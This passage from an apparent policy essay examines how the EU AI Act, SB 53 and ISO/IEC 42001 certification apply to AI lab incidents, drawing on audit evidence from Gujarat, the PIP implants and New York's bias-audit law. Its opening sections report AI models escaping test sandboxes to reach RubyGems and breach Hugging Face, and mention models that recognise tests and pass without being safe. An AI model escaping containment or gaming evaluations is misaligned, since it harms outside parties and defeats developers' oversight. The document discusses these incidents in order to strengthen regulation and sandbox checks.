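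The Code's testing rules also make a secure environment more important. To find out the worst a model can do, evaluators remove its safeguards and give it tools. This is good practice, but it means the sandbox has to contain the version of the model most likely to cause harm.

The Code requires a company to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. In another incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues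 that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

SB 53 covers internal use more directly, since a large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally gets around the developer's controls. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that only exposed data might not have to be reported.

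An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could have covered the test computers if they were within the certificate's scope. The auditor would have checked them only against the company's own isolation rules, because the standard contains no technical specification for a sandbox.

### The research exemption

Whether the AI Act applied to these tests is in dispute. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers therefore think the Act did not cover the tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex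 questions.

The Commission told Soares that the duties last for "the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large pre-training run. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would include internally deployed models, along with the objections to them.

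The Commission's argument is strong for a model that later goes on sale, because the assessment before release would mean little if the company could ignore everything that happened in training. The argument is weaker for a model that never goes on sale, and OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach this way. The Commission might try to show that this model was a version of a released one, since under the Code one model can include several versions.

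It could also rely on the effects of the breach. The law firm Weil advises that models used only internally are generally out of scope unless they are essential to a product or service or affect individuals' rights. If an intrusion exposed personal data, the exception for individuals' rights might apply.

Article 2(8) itself has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as something a provider does on purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to stay inside the laboratory, so a court might decide that the exception doesn't apply, even if a model attacked a real company. That would be odd, because a company that planned a test on a real network would have more duties than one that caused the same damage through a badly configured sandbox.

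The AI Office has begun to use its powers. It sent formal requests for information to two companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, Constantin reports, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, the office's first requests to providers concern security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

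On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

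### Standards, better measurement or audits

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called it a possible starting point for global standards. The incidents strengthen the case for writing some of those standards now. Engineers can check, without a theory of machine intelligence, whether a test computer can connect to the internet. A standard could require them to do this before every dangerous test and to stop the test if the model gets out. It would apply equally to all developers, who now each write their own rules.

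Critics can reply that standards take too long to produce. EN 18286 took about three years from the Commission's first request to its citation, and a standard that takes that long could prescribe methods that developers of these models have already abandoned. To address this problem, the chairs recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A standard for sandboxes would probably go out of date more slowly than one for measuring a model's ability to deceive.

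The argument for waiting to set standards is strongest for dangerous abilities. In a 2024 essay, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued that evaluation has to mature into a science before people can rely on it for high-stakes decisions. The Commission's Joint Research Centre says safety benchmarks for systemic risks are still in development. If a standard fixed a pass mark for a poor test, developers would train models to pass it, and a model that recognised the test might pass without being safe.

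But waiting has a drawback, because companies are already releasing these models under their own thresholds. The Joint Research Centre proposes applying the more rigorous and expensive evaluations only to models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields, and it doesn't recommend waiting for perfect tests. A standard could also require developers to report their methods and uncertainty without setting a pass mark, which would give researchers better evidence for choosing one later.

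Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the auditing institute AVERI, argues that independent auditors should have deep access to frontier developers' confidential information and check what a company does as well as what its models can do. This would address a weakness in the present rules, since a safety report can describe a good procedure for stopping tests while staff ignore the alarms. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly writes that the AI Office cannot enforce the Act through information requests alone.

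The main difficulty is the lack of a common standard. Auditors would mostly check each company against its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. They would also need access to unreleased models, which creates another way for the models to be stolen, and many would depend on fees from a few developers. The Code requires external evaluators to be financially independent of the company, but the European Commission is still working out detailed requirements for their independence and qualifications.

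An auditor could start checking the test environment before those questions are settled. The auditor would run a harmless program in the sandbox to try to contact an outside server, and repeat the attempt whenever the company changes the configuration. Anthropic traced its incidents to a configuration error that had connected the models to the internet while their instructions described a simulation. A check like this would probably have found the connection before the tests began.

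## Whether certification changes what organisations do

A sandbox check protects outsiders only if the auditor reports a failure honestly and the company then corrects it. There is little evidence on how often this happens in AI, but researchers have studied for decades whether certified factories and offices behave better than uncertified ones.

Comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones can mislead, because careful organisations may be keener to get certified. Suppose 100 careful lenders wrongly refuse 5% of reliable applicants, and 100 careless lenders wrongly refuse 15%. If 60 of the careful lenders and 20 of the careless ones get certified, certified lenders wrongly refuse 7.5% on average and the others about 11.7%, although no lender has changed anything. An applicant could still use the certificate to find a better lender, but not if a law made all 200 lenders get certified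 and they went on working as before. A legislator therefore needs to know whether certification itself improves behaviour.

### ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to see what happens to employees after a company adopts ISO 9001. According to the paper's online appendix, they used a statistical model to estimate how likely each company was to adopt the standard in a given year, from data such as its payroll, number of employees and past injuries. They could then compare adopters with companies that had been about as likely to adopt but hadn't.

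The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster than the surviving non-adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

Matching removes only the differences researchers can measure. A manager who expects to close the company next year is unlikely to pay for a certificate, so selection could explain part of the difference in survival. The small change in injuries is probably more relevant to AI, because worker safety, like fairness to loan applicants, is not the main purpose of a quality system. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) argues that a well-designed programme can have such side benefits because it changes a company's internal practices. Levine and Toffel's result suggests that these benefits may be modest.

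ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, deals more directly with harm to outsiders. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it regulates how a company manages a problem but sets no limit on the result. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities with large air emissions. Certified facilities reduced their pollution more than the others, even after the study accounted for past emissions and for the facilities' choice to join.

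Certified companies differ in ways the average doesn't show. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes a study by Aravind and Christmann, who separated companies that used ISO 14001 in their daily work from those that had put little time or money into maintaining their system. Customers saw the same certificate from both groups. The companies with weak systems did not have significantly better environmental performance than companies without the standard. That doesn't prove that their certificates had no effect, since a study can miss a small one.

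The bank could behave the same way. Its data steward might check the loan records properly for a few weeks before each yearly audit and hurry through them for the rest of the year. Auditors who sample records from every month are more likely to notice, but only if the steward hasn't filled in the missing ones afterwards.

### The trial in Gujarat

Certifiers also have a reason to be lenient, because the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a randomised trial with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

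Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The rules already contained safeguards, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowing it to lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

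The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning |
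| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the audits matched the rechecks |

An auditor's risk of being rechecked grows with each reading they invent. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked by the colleges, an auditor who invents ten has an 89% chance that at least one will be rechecked.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect a recheck. Auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the rechecks found 59% above it. Auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not suspiciously low, for 73% of the plants. The colleges found readings in that range at only 19%.

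Under the old system, about 56% of recheck readings across all pollutants met the limits, but the share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher. Under the new system, this gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Some auditors still understated pollution, since 39% of their particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. This is strong evidence that the arrangement, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused the false reports.

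Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found a difference of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, where the average was 191 and the limit 30. The improvement was mainly in water pollution. The effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

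Hardly any more plants met the limits than before, because only the dirtiest ones, which had a penalty to fear from honest reports, cleaned up. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. The regulator threatened to close plants, or had their power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was at most one and a half times the limit.

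The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had their own effect. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors later. By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

### What this means for AI certifiers

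AI certifiers have the same conflict of interest, which Duflo and colleagues believe exists in every market for outside audits. The impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 42006 don't remove it, and Gujarat's auditors also worked under formal safeguards.

The rate of false reports may differ from the rate in Gujarat. The certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 include large companies with reputations to protect, and accreditation bodies watch some of their audits. But an auditor who knows they are being watched will probably be thorough that day, which is why the Gujarat rechecks were unannounced.

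Rechecking is also harder for a management system than for a water sample, which a second laboratory can measure, because two auditors may honestly disagree about whether the bank's risk assessment is adequate. An accreditation body could still repeat the factual checks, such as recounting the duplicate loans in a training run that the auditor had approved, or running the credit model on the same test data. Paying certifiers from a common fund would be a larger change, and certifiers who benefit from being easy to work with would have reason to oppose it.

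### The PIP breast implants

An honest auditor can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice set out much of the history in its 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*.

1. In 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, as EU law on medical devices required before it could put the CE marking on its implants.
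2. TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory eight times between November 1998 and January 2008. It announced every visit. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence beforehand.
3. The company's documents described an approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records, and it never had an implant tested. According to the patient who brought the case, delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved gel.
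4. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French inspectors went to the factory and found the industrial silicone. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was also at fault. The Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim. In 2021, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

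EU rules on medical devices now require notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples during the visit.

An AI company could deceive an auditor in much the same way by presenting one model and using another. Notified bodies under the AI Act also rely heavily on a provider's quality system and documents. On a surprise visit, the auditor could take 100 recent loan decisions and check whether the approved model gives the same scores. This would reveal a substituted credit model unless the bank had also falsified its decision records. The test would be less conclusive for a chatbot, whose answers vary even when the model is the same.

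### New York City's bias-audit law

The best evidence on audits of AI comes from New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare the tool's selection rate for each sex, race or ethnicity with the rate for the group selected most often. The law sets no minimum ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and how to interpret the evidence.

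For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, for up to half an hour each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) likewise reports only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others can decide that theirs aren't covered. The law applies if, for instance, a tool's score counts for more than any other factor. An employer that weights the score at 40%, the interview at 35% and experience at 25% therefore needs an audit. If it swaps the first two weights, it may not need one, even though the software is the same. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to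 them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but kept them elsewhere, so the law changed where it used the tools without making them fairer.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding the results may be rational for these employers, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost much more.

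Auditors in Gujarat reported false results, while employers in New York could withhold unfavourable ones. A public register to which auditors sent all results would make withholding them harder, but employers could still decide that they didn't need an audit.

The city did little to challenge such decisions. New York State's comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff examined the same material and found at least 17 possible problems. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, yet when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the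 agency.

The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to prepare for tougher enforcement, including by listing their automated hiring tools. If more employers publish audits as a result, that would support the lesson from Gujarat that companies respond to information when they expect someone to act on it.

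Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the New York audits measure what a tool does. But the problem of scope is similar, since the bank can leave the credit model out of its certificate.

### The case for certification

Defenders of certification can reply that these examples show it falling short of an ideal auditor, when the realistic alternative is often no audit at all. A company that wants a certificate has to name the people responsible, write down its procedures and correct its mistakes by a deadline. Many managers would otherwise postpone this work for years. Potoski and Prakash's results suggest that the routine can reduce harm even when the standard sets no limit on that harm. Defenders can add that auditors are not detectives, and that a founder determined to cheat, like PIP's, will fool most of them. Even New York's law put previously unavailable figures about hiring tools online.

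This argument applies well to companies that mean to use the standard, but less well to those that want only the certificate. A misleading certificate can do more harm than none if people stop checking for themselves. The Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000), based on a two-year study, similarly judged that ISO 14001 would be an excellent tool if companies applied it conscientiously, but could be counter-productive without transparency and accountability.

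No published study appears to have tested whether companies build better models or treat people better after being certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard is three years old, and a certificate issued in late 2024 doesn't expire until late 2027, so few companies have been through a full certification cycle.

A certifier with a waiting list could make such a study possible by admitting companies in random order. Researchers would use the same method to measure the error rates of admitted and waiting companies' models at the start and again a year later. Random order would address selection bias, because both groups would have wanted the certificate.
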